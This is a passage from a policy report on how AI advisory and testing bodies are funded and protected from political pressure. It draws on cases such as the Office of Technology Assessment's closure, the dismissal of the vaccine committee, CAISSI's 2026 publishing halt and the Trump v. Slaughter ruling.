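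After the first round there would be 120 forecasts to compare. If the difference in Brier scores between the two kinds of group typically varied by 0.2 from question to question, and the questions were independent, the organisers could estimate the average difference to within about 0.04. In practice the estimate would be less precise, because a single breakthrough can settle ten questions about AI at once. The organisers might therefore miss a small benefit from permanence, but they would probably detect a large one.

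The experiment would not show whether governments act on warnings. To find that out, someone would have to record every warning a real body issued, the office that received it, and any decision that followed, much as the English study tracked topics sent to NICE.

As a much cheaper first step, the members of the UN Panel and the EU Scientific Panel could now privately answer LEAP's next set of questions, and the institute could publish each panel's median beside everyone else's. Within a year or so, the results would begin to show whether panel members forecast better than the survey's other respondents, whose forecasts governments can already read for free. The comparison would not isolate the effect of a panel being permanent.

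## How such bodies are funded, and what protects the budget

An advisory body costs very little by government standards. The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), a group of academics who assess research on society, expected its funding needs to rise from €1.5 million to €2.5 million between 2024 and 2027, according to its *Partnership and funding* page. It seeks many kinds of donor so that none can interfere. Sums this small are fairly easy to raise, but funders can also withdraw them easily because few voters or officials would notice.

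### Five sources of money

| Source | Who can apply pressure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Host department's yearly budget | Ministers and senior officials | Leave posts empty or move the money elsewhere, without a vote |
| Separate line voted by parliament | The majority in parliament | Cut or delete the line, in public |
| Voluntary donations | The largest donors | Earmark money for favoured topics, or stop giving |
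| Levy on industry | Companies and the legislators they lobby | Fight over the rate, or over renewing the levy |
| Endowment | The founder and the trustees | Choose friendly trustees, or refuse to top up a fund that runs low |

PCAST depends on a host department, the Department of Energy, whose officials could cut the council's funding without a vote in Congress. A separate line in the federal budget would make a cut visible and prevent the department from spending the money on anything else.

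An endowment gives the most protection, but it requires a large sum at the start. A body that spends $3 million a year and draws 4 percent a year from its investments needs $75 million. The nearest example in the technology industry is Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on what users may post. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust from which it cannot withdraw the money. But the trust spends its capital, so the board still relies on Meta for top-ups.

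### The UN Panel's donors

In February 2026 a reporter asked António Guterres how an organisation running out of money would support the new Panel. He replied that there would be many ways to find funding for a purpose of global interest, according to the United Nations transcript.

The UN General Assembly had encouraged donations to supplement the UN's existing resources, for example to pay for travel from developing countries. Within five months, the donations were essential. The secretariat writes in the preliminary report that without its donors the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

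The "existing resources" are also shrinking. The UN began 2026 with no cash reserves and an approved regular budget of $3.45 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). On 1 July, the day the Panel published its preliminary report, the UN's controller said cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August unless more came in. The United States owes the most, and without new payments its arrears would reach about $1.8 billion by the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The UN Secretariat has lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, and Guterres has proposed cutting a further $40.8 million for 2027, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

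The American arrears make the Panel more dependent on donors, because the Secretariat is losing posts that it could otherwise lend to the Panel. The arrears are not aimed at the Panel, though the United States voted against it.

Naming Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors without giving amounts arguably falls short of the General Assembly's call for contributions to be "made public". The amounts matter because if Germany gave 80 percent of the money, its withdrawal could close the Panel's operations, whereas no donor would have that power if each gave a quarter. Some of the support was in kind, which could mean a free meeting room or an official on loan. Lending an official would give a donor far more opportunity to influence a report than lending a room.

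The Omidyar Network Fund, a donor to the Panel, may also own shares in Anthropic, whose models the Panel's report discusses. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. The quoted passage doesn't give the size of the holding or the legal entity that owns it, so the shareholder may not be the Fund. Readers of the Panel's report should be told whether it is.

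The common pool that Tucker and colleagues recommend would stop a donor from buying a thematic brief on a subject it favours, but a large donor could still leave. Finding donors with no stake in the subject is also hard. For example, Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, discloses beneath the article that it has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies manages both the Panel's secretariat and its fundraising. The United Nations report lists two of the office's staff under "Fundraising & Logistics". They have to keep donors content while their colleagues help the Panel finish texts that donors may dislike. A separate fundraiser with no access to drafts would be a cheap improvement.

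### What happens when one donor leaves

Suppose a panel spends $3 million a year, $1.8 million of it on 12 staff and $1.2 million on meetings, travel, translation and research. One government gives $1 million a year, and on 1 January it announces that it will give nothing more.

If the panel has no reserve and keeps all its staff, losing a third of its budget means cutting $1 million from the $1.2 million it spends on meetings and research, or five-sixths of that money. The panel could instead dismiss staff, who each cost $150,000 a year. With three months' notice, each dismissal saves only $112,500 in the first year, so the panel would have to dismiss nine of the 12 to cover the loss.

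| | No reserve | $500,000 reserve | $1 million reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left this year for meetings, travel and research, if all staff stay | $200,000 | $700,000 | $1.2 million |
| Gap next year if no new donor appears | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

A full reserve lets the panel publish that year's report on time and gives it 12 months to find another donor, but it doesn't replace the lost money after that. The reserve is most valuable before a donor leaves. A donor who dislikes a draft in May can hint that next year's money is uncertain. Co-chairs without a reserve would then have to think about nine people's jobs while they edit, while those with one at least know that the threat cannot stop the report.

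A panel with a $3 million budget that saved 5 percent of it each year would need almost seven years to build a $1 million reserve, and its first members' terms would have ended long before then. Donors could provide the same protection sooner by pledging money for three years and promising a year's notice before they stop. A cap on each donor's share, like the 20 percent limit that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for their own body, would reduce the most the panel could lose if one donor left to $600,000 a year.

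Budget rules can prevent an organisation from saving, as they did at the UN. For 75 years the UN had to credit unspent budget funds to member states, even when the money was unspent only because those states had never paid it. The General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June 2026 for a four-year trial, and the UN now returns only money it has. Without the change, it would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027.

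### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the best-known American body of this kind, within a year of a change in the majority, even though the office had a legal mandate, its own budget line and a carefully balanced board. Congress had created the OTA in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the President's experts. Over more than two decades, it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

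Its board had six senators and six representatives, with each chamber's members split equally between the parties. The chair alternated between the chambers. The board appointed the director, who sat on it without a vote. Committee chairs and the board could request studies. The office set out options for Congress without recommending any.

The yearly budget of the US Office of Technology Assessment grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. The American Institute of Physics (AIP 2007) gives a staff of about 200 in the final year, while the American Physical Society (APS) gives about 150. The difference is probably due to contractors, whom some official figures seem to include. Congress capped the number of employees, not counting contractors, at 143.

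The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 had promised to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. They and earlier critics made four main complaints about OTA.

- It duplicated other work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee that set its budget, said Congress's research service and its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same job.
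- It was slow. A study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said reports often arrived well after Congress had decided.
- It was biased. Conservatives were angry about its work on President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles, which Senator Jesse Helms called "pernicious and distorted".
- It cost too much, with some contracts running over budget.

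The complaint about speed was probably the most justified. An office that takes 18 months to study a technology would have little to tell Congress about frontier AI. Senator Daniel Inouye answered the complaint about duplication by saying that the auditors were not scientists and that the research service was already busy, and Packard himself said OTA had "done a good job". The charge of bias is harder to settle. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls but accused one of its divisions of setting out to discredit the missile shield. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, thought the office had simply seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed.

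Some Republicans tried to save the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Amo Houghton proposed moving it to the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million. According to the Senate appropriations committee's report on the bill, the House adopted a transfer, but the committee objected that a merger would damage the research service. The final law did not include a transfer and gave OTA $3.6 million to close down. Its funding ended in February 1996.

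### Why a balanced board did not save it

OTA's 12-member board could stop one party from ordering a slanted study, but it had no power over the appropriations committees, which decided the office's funding every year. Congress could therefore close OTA by leaving its funding out of an annual spending bill, without repealing the law that created the office, dismissing the director or winning a vote on the board.

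The board was also at its weakest when Congress ended OTA's funding, because the House never formally appointed its members to the board in that Congress and only the senators were left to act. The board's formal balance between the parties had not won the trust of both, either. Democrats had controlled the House throughout OTA's existence until 1995, and many Republicans associated the office with Democratic control.

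It had few other defenders. Critics said it answered mainly to the members of its own board, which left it with few grateful clients. A body that helps 12 legislators very well may be easier to abolish than one that helps 200 adequately. Closing it saved only about $22 million a year, and the closure's value to the new majority was partly symbolic.

Multi-year funding might have delayed the closure, but the same majority could have cancelled that funding. The American case therefore suggests only that budget protections make cuts slower and politically harder, which helps more against an irritated minister than against a determined parliament.

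### Thirty years of attempts to bring it back

The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it, but it has not done so. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* (2006) describes bills in 2003 and 2004 to restore the funding or to give the work to GAO, and none became law. Supporters tried again in 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment*. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million, but the final budget included no money for it.

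On 2 May 2025, 34 House Democrats again requested $6 million, as Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reports. They addressed their request, the *FY26 OTA Final Letter* (2025), to the leaders of the subcommittee that Packard had chaired. Representative Mark Takano's office has promised a new bill but has not given a date.

Congress has meanwhile built up a substitute inside GAO. It funded a trial study in 2002 and provided $2.5 million for technology assessment in the 2008 budget. In 2019, GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team with 49 analysts and plans for up to 140. This arrangement has been more durable than a separate office, partly because GAO has many other users in Congress. But GAO as a whole published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, and its mandate for them came from committee reports, not law. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill by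 the congressional National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would give that team a basis in law.

A larger host is not fully safe either. In June 2025 the House appropriations committee approved a 49 percent cut to GAO, according to CSRL's *OTA* page, a page supporting OTA's return. Congress eventually kept GAO's budget roughly level. A small office would have been less likely to survive the same proposal.

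### Hungary's fiscal council

Hungary is the starkest case from public finance. After years of large deficits, its parliament created a fiscal council in 2008 and gave the three members nine-year terms and a staff of economists. György Kopits, a former International Monetary Fund official, chaired it.

A new government with a two-thirds majority took office in 2010. The council criticised its budget plans, and around the end of the year parliament removed nearly all of the council's funding, and the economists lost their jobs. The replacement council consisted of the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the country's president, and it had almost no staff of its own.

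The new council has more formal power than the old one, since the constitution has required its consent before parliament can pass a budget since 2012. But its members cannot afford to make their own forecasts, so they have to rely on other institutions' numbers when they decide whether to use this power. AI bodies can also gain legal powers while losing the capacity to use them. The EU Scientific Panel's right to send an alert, for example, would be much less useful if nobody paid for the work needed to write one.

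### The OECD principles, and whether they work

In 2014 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted 22 principles for independent fiscal institutions. Under these principles, an institution should have enough money to do everything its mandate requires, including paying its members and staff. The government should publish the institution's budget and treat it like those of other independent bodies, such as the national audit office. Funding commitments that last several years can further protect the institution from political pressure.

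The UN Panel meets none of these standards fully. It has no published budget, its members are unpaid, and no donor has announced a multi-year commitment.

The evidence that the principles work is suggestive at best. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, who checks government spending, began work in 2008 inside the Library of Parliament. After the first officer, Kevin Page, published an estimate of the cost of the war in Afghanistan that embarrassed the government, the library cut his planned budget by about a third. The money came back after a public outcry, and a 2017 law made the office separate from the library. Sweden's finance minister also talked of cutting the budget of the country's fiscal council after it criticised him. These cases show that even in well-run democracies, fiscal bodies can face threats to their budgets after displeasing the government, but not that a multi-year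 budget would have prevented this. Governments that grant such budgets may also be ones that were already unlikely to retaliate.

Outside users of a council's reports may protect its budget more than any rule does. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the country's fiscal council. Investors sold British government bonds, partly because the forecast was missing, and ministers soon promised to publish one. Nobody trades on the reports of the UN Panel or the EU Scientific Panel. Insurers and large buyers of AI systems could come to rely on such reports, but until they do, a government that cuts a panel's funding will face few immediate consequences.

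### The institutes that supply the evidence

Even an advisory body with a secure budget would suffer if governments cut the institutes that test models, because it depends on them for evidence that does not come from developers. Governments started these institutes with very different sums. Britain committed £100 million in 2023, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years in 2024. In the United States, Congress allowed "up to" $10 million in the 2024 budget, so the Commerce Department could lawfully have spent much less.

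Recent funding has tended to follow events. On 3 December 2026, Canada's AI minister announced C$2 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to spend on cybersecurity research, days after the government disclosed an apparent AI-enabled attack on some of its systems, according to Global News. This is a sensible use of the money, but an institute that grows through such grants will study recent emergencies and may have little left for dangers ministers don't yet know about.

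Britain's institute also houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, so one department's budget supports both a main source of the report's evidence and the people who help assemble it. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was Bengio's role as the report's chair, according to Kahl. Paying an expert's institute for its help is normal, but it means that the chair's editorial freedom and his institute's income depend on the same government.

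### Making companies pay without giving them control

Frontier developers have plenty of money and create the risks, so there is a fair case for making them pay for these bodies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees brokers under a government regulator and gets its funding from the brokerage industry. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

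Critics of such plans point to the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same would happen if AI companies chose and paid their own evaluators. They propose a compulsory fund that companies would pay into in advance. A separate administrator would choose the evaluators, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would have any part in running the fund. Part of the money would be kept in a protected reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and no funder could veto its use.

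In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) would let companies pay for shared testing tools, but would accept no industry money for defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". They also want companies to commit money and access to their models together, for several years, so that companies can't quietly withdraw either one.

Both proposals concern people who test models or write standards. An advisory body is closer to those who write standards, because it tells governments which risks deserve attention, and a small bias in that advice could affect every later test. The stricter rule therefore seems right for voluntary gifts from companies. A compulsory levy is different because companies cannot threaten to withdraw the money.

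Some evidence suggests that industry money need not compromise the science. The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies air pollution with joint funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and separate committees choose and review the research. Industry had attacked two studies that linked fine particles to early deaths, but the institute's reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed them. This is only one case, and the institute also had public money.

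The weakness of a levy is that it can make the body's income depend on the industry's size. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was running at $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. A levy of one hundredth of one percent on that revenue would have raised about $3 million, enough to pay for the panel in the earlier example. But if governments acted on the panel's warnings and this cut the companies' revenue by a third, the panel would lose about $1 million a year, the same gap as if a large donor had left.

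The remedy is to set the budget first and then divide the bill among companies. The PCAOB, the American board that oversees company auditors, is funded this way. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget, and companies must then pay their shares of it. Under the same method, a one-third fall in AI revenue would raise the levy rate by half and leave the panel's income unchanged.

Companies could still attack the levy itself. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and Congress has to renew the fees every five years after talks between the agency and the industry, which gives the companies a chance to ask for something in return. The PCAOB spreads its costs over thousands of firms, but a levy on frontier AI would fall on perhaps ten, which could easily coordinate their lobbying. Parliament could reduce this risk by collecting the levy as an ordinary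 tax and funding the advisory body from a separate budget line, fixed for several years. The companies would still pay for the advice, but the advisers would not need to know or care how much each had paid.

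## Dismissal, dissolution and replacement, and the legal protections

A secure budget gives an advisory body little protection if the government can remove the advisers. Ministers can quieten such a body in at least seven ways without cutting its funding: they can let its mandate run out, dissolve it, dismiss a member, replace all the members, leave posts empty, put its staff under a different boss or stop it from publishing. Closing a body set up by its own law usually requires a vote, but most of the other methods require only a letter, and posts stay empty if the minister does nothing.

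### Closing a body, or letting it lapse

The British government set up an AI Council in 2019, with members from companies and universities. It closed the council in 2023 as ministers turned to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The council had no basis in statute, so ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament.

A law that Congress passed in 2020 requires the US Commerce Department to have a National AI Advisory Committee. The department named the first members in April 2022, for three-year terms. The committee wrote advice for the incoming Trump administration at the start of 2025 and does not appear to have published anything since. Congress has not abolished it, but a law like this achieves little if the department stops appointing members and nobody sues.

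On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration, the acting head of the Homeland Security Department ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources. The committees included the AI Safety and Security Board, which advised on the use of AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure. Its members had included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, whose fame and wealth did not protect the board.

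The same letter removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were partway through investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American phone companies. They could not finish the investigation privately because they no longer had access to the evidence. A body that mainly reviews published research is easier to rebuild outside government. If the UN Panel closed, its members could keep writing reports, but former members of the EU Scientific Panel would lose access to companies' confidential documents.

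Companies can drop their own advisers just as quickly. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one of the eight members, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member had resigned. Google's managers could have replaced or defended James, but they had no obligation to do either, and ending the whole council was simpler. The council had not had time to give any advice, so the pressure came from its critics rather than from a host who disliked its advice.

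In 2013, a newly elected Australian government wanted to abolish two climate bodies, only one of which had its own Act. The Climate Commission, which explained climate science to the public, had none, and the environment minister abolished it on 19 September, the day after the government took office. The Climate Change Authority, which advised on emissions targets, was the one with an Act. The lower house voted to repeal that Act, but the government never got the repeal through the Senate.

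The authority survived, but it lost most of its staff, its chair resigned in 2015, and the government filled the empty seats with people of its own choosing. Because it still existed in 2022, a different government could ask it for advice on a new emissions target without first passing a law to create an adviser. Within days of the commission's abolition, its members set up a private Climate Council funded by public donations. They could still speak to the public, but ministers no longer had any reason to reply.

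### Dismissing one adviser

In October 2009 the British home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt had argued in a lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. He had also criticised the government for putting cannabis in a stricter legal class against the council's advice. Johnson said Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy.

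A 1971 Act established the council and requires ministers to consult it before they change a drug's legal class. The Act kept the council in existence but did not protect its chair from dismissal. Five other members resigned within two weeks, which embarrassed the government more than the lecture had.

In March 2010 the government published principles for its dealings with scientific advisers. Under these principles, advisers are free to publish and present their own research, and ministers should not prejudge advice and should explain in public why they reject it. The rule on publishing would have helped Nutt's case. But the principles are not law, and they list no grounds for dismissal. Both sides are also expected to avoid undermining mutual trust, and a minister in Johnson's position could easily cite that to justify a dismissal. A year later Parliament dropped the requirement that the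 drugs council include people from particular professions, such as medicine and pharmacy, which gave ministers more freedom over who sits on it.

### Replacing everyone, or no one

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The committee recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its votes determine which ones most private health plans must cover free of charge.

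Members served overlapping four-year terms, which were meant to stop any one administration from replacing everybody at once. Kennedy gave this as a reason for the removals, writing at the time that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. The committee's rules did not prevent him from removing members before their terms ended.

Leaving an advisory body's seats empty attracts less attention than dismissing its members, partly because journalists have no dismissed chair to interview. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) had no members from January 2017, when President Obama's appointees left, until October 2019, although nobody had abolished it.

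### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

In 2026 CAISSI, the American testing office, lost two directors, its public reports and, informally, its place in the chain of command.

In April the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director of CAISSI because of his ties to the company, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) notes in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody gave a reason. The head of CAISSI's parent institute has also served as its acting director since then.

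In May White House officials told the office to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was supposed to last while the administration carried out a new executive order. By November the office was still not publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although members of Congress had been asking why since August.

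Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Other people quoted in the story think that being closer to the President could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

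Both could happen. There is also a reasonable security argument for publishing less about models that can carry out cyberattacks, since a detailed assessment might help an attacker. That would justify cutting passages from a report, as the EU does with trade secrets. It less clearly justifies withholding everything for five months, including results that are no use to attackers.

OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve the office's power, and Hindustan Times describes the halt as part of a struggle between security officials and others inside the administration over who evaluates models. The halt was therefore not simply a case of companies silencing an inspector. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an industry or a government has captured such an office, because the reports stop in either case.

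On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This would make the centre harder to close, but the administration did not close it. Unless a law also limits the dismissal of directors and requires publication, the administration could still repeat most of what it did in 2026.

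### A legal duty to publish

American climate science is a test of what a publication duty can do. A 1990 law requires the government to give Congress an assessment of climate change at least every four years. In November 2018 the first Trump administration published one that contradicted the President's views, although it did so on the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans were following the news.

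In April 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed all of the nearly 400 people working on the next assessment. The legal duty to publish was the same as in 2018, but in 2018 officials would have had to suppress a finished text, whereas in 2025 the writing had barely begun. A duty to publish is therefore most useful when reports are short and frequent, because there is less time to remove the people writing them. A panel that issues briefs within weeks, as the UN Panel did in September, is better protected than one with a single large report in progress.

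### How the vaccine lawsuit stands

In July 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over Kennedy's changes to the vaccine committee. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership, by choosing replacements without the screening the committee had used for decades (BioSpace, *Kennedy's Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge*, 2026). He blocked 13 of the new members from serving, set aside the votes they had taken, and blocked a cut in the number of vaccines that the CDC recommends for all children.

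This is one of the strongest rulings anyone has won under the balance requirement. But it came nine months after the removals, and it didn't reinstate any of the 17.

The government appealed only the part of the ruling that blocked the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer argued that the order stops the committee from meeting, because the court might block any new members too. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law allowed this remedy, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). No decision had been reported by early December.

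The lawsuit has left the country without a working vaccine committee. Experts quoted in *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* (UA.News) say Kennedy can still appoint new members by the proper procedure. The health department did not ask for nominations until 30 October, and it set a deadline of 31 December (Demasi, 2026, *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*). The committee is therefore unlikely to meet before 2027.

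The lack of a vaccine committee already affects patients' insurance coverage. In August the FDA approved Moderna's new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but most private insurers do not have to pay for it without a committee recommendation. If there is none by the end of 2026, they will not have to pay until at least January 2029, UA.News reports. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over, does cover the vaccine because Congress wrote flu vaccine coverage into law instead of leaving the decision to a committee, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

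Even when a court stops a minister from using a packed committee, it cannot easily make him appoint a good one. If the committee is left unable to work, that may suit a minister who never wanted its advice almost as well as a committee that agreed with him.

AI advisers would probably find it harder to get even this far. The medical groups could point to recommendations that changed what doctors did and what insurers paid, but if a president packed PCAST, a critic would have to show that a report to the President had injured somebody.

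### When a conflict rule removes the scientists

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from serving on its advisory committees. He presented this as a rule against conflicts of interest, but it did not bar people who took money from the industries the agency regulates. Several academics had to choose between their seats and their grants.

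A federal judge in New York struck down the ban in February 2020 because the agency had not properly explained why it was abandoning its policy of letting grant-holders serve. The agency did not appeal. By the time of the ruling, the ban had been in force for 27 months, and the ruling did not undo the appointments Pruitt and his successor had made during that time.

The next administration undid them by dismissing people. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's head of the agency, dismissed every member of its two main science committees and invited new applications, arguing that this was necessary to restore the committees' credibility. In January 2025 officials of the new Trump administration dismissed the committees' members again. Regan may have had a better reason than the officials before and after him, but he set a precedent for his successors.

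AI advisory bodies could be manipulated in the same way. A rule that barred people with grants from AI safety charities but allowed those with grants from developers would look like an ethics reform and would change a panel's views, as would the opposite rule. Conflict-of-interest rules are safer if they treat all sources of funding alike and apply only to future appointments.

### Removal for cause after *Trump v. Slaughter*

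Congress used to protect the members of many American commissions by letting the President remove them only for cause, meaning on listed grounds such as neglect of duty or misconduct. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to end this protection for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.

President Trump had dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025 without accusing them of anything on the list. The dismissal letters described their continued service as "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026). The Court held that the President must be free to remove officials who use executive power, because they must answer to him. It overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect such commissioners.

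Dozens of other agencies have similar rules, which now look unlikely to survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The main exception is the Federal Reserve. The Court upheld the protection of its governors on the same day because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI body would lack.

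The ruling may leave Congress more freedom to protect members of bodies that only advise. The Court kept one part of the 1935 decision, the observation that a body which "exercises no part of the executive power" need not come under the President's power of removal. The Court said that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing rules or suing. A panel that only publishes reports does none of this, so on that reading Congress could create an AI advisory panel whose members a president could dismiss only for misconduct.

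No court has confirmed this reading, and there is reason for caution. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices without executive power, and neither is much like an advisory committee of professors. Congress has clearer authority over bodies that help it do its own work, such as the Government Accountability Office or a revived Office of Technology Assessment. The Supreme Court accepts that Congress may set these up, as long as it doesn't impose them on the President. But they would depend on the majority in Congress, and a congressional majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

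People who design AI bodies often want to give them stronger powers, but if this reading is right, doing so in the United States would make the members easier to dismiss. A board that could block a model's release would be enforcing a law against private companies, so a president could dismiss its members at will. Members of a board that could only publish its opinion of the model might still be protected from dismissal.

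The Court also left open how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints, which could matter for CAISSI's director. A federal appeals court ruling in November about Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, is encouraging. A 2021 law bars anyone from removing the broadcaster's director without the approval of a separate advisory board. Trump had dismissed six of the board's seven members, which left the board unable to approve the removal of the director, Michael Abramowitz. Officials tried to fire him anyway, and the three judges ruled unanimously that this was unlawful, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*.

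The law protected Abramowitz's post better than it protected the broadcaster. The administration had put him and about 1,300 others on indefinite leave, and the ruling did not settle what happens to the other employees.

Congress could also require a quorum, a minimum number of members who must be present before a commission can act. The Congressional Research Service suggests this to keep a president from running a commission with one or two loyal members. A quorum makes sense for a regulator, because a president who empties the commission also stops it from using its powers. But it can prevent an advisory body from giving advice, as happened when the vaccine committee lacked a quorum and could not issue recommendations. A better rule for an advisory body would let the remaining members publish, with a note of how many seats are empty.

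### The AI bodies' own terms

Members of the EU Scientific Panel have the clearest written protection of any AI advisers. The Commission may end a member's term if the member resigns, loses independence from AI providers, fails to declare interests properly or breaks confidentiality. Giving an unwelcome opinion is not one of the grounds, so a member dismissed for that could probably challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

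The list has two weaknesses. First, the Commission and its AI Office decide whether a member has broken the rules, and the Commission also picks the replacement, normally from a reserve list of candidates it has already vetted. Second, the Commission doesn't need a reason not to renew a member's term. All 60 terms run for two years from June 2026, so in June 2028 it could replace the whole panel without dismissing anyone.

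The European Commission could also shrink the panel. Under its regulation, it sets the number of members for each term after consulting the member states' AI Board, with a maximum of 60 and no stated minimum. However, the rules call for at least one expert from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply, which implies a panel of about 30.

Staggered terms would fix much of this. If half of the 60 seats came up each year, the Commission could replace at most 30 members in one round, one fewer than the 31 votes a qualified alert needs. Appointing a new majority would take two rounds, a year apart. To start the cycle, the Commission could give half of the 2028 panel a one-year term and the other half the usual two years.

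A single longer term would protect members' independence better, because a member who cannot be reappointed has nothing to gain from pleasing the Commission. The drawback, as with cooling-off periods, is that members' knowledge of frontier models goes out of date. A single three-year term seems a fair compromise, and the panel could still consult former members.

UN Panel members have three-year terms that all end in February 2029. The General Assembly's resolution has no rule on dismissal, which could mean that nobody can remove a member or that the Assembly can do so for any reason. The first seems more likely in practice. The Assembly appointed all 40 members by name, so a government that wanted one removed would have to win over many other governments, which the United States failed to do when it opposed the Panel. A government can more easily put pressure on its own citizens, for example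 through a member's job at a public university, and UN rules can do little to prevent that.

The Panel's members also have no obvious court to turn to. The UN is immune from lawsuits in national courts, and its employment tribunals hear cases from staff, which panel members are not.

PCAST's members have no protection, and the President can dismiss them as freely as he chose them. The Supreme Court struck down limits on his power over commissions, but those limits had never applied to PCAST's members.

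### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause sets a date when a body's mandate ends or comes up for renewal. Governments create committees more readily than they close them, and the date forces someone to ask whether the body is still useful. Most American advisory committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

What happens to an advisory body if nobody acts matters more than the date it is due to end or be reviewed. PCAST ends in January 2027 unless the President extends it, so he can close it by doing nothing, without having to give a reason. The UN Panel presumably continues if governments cannot agree, because the General Assembly's resolution sets no end date. The Assembly decided that it "may" consider whether the Panel's terms should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the session that begins in September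 2027.

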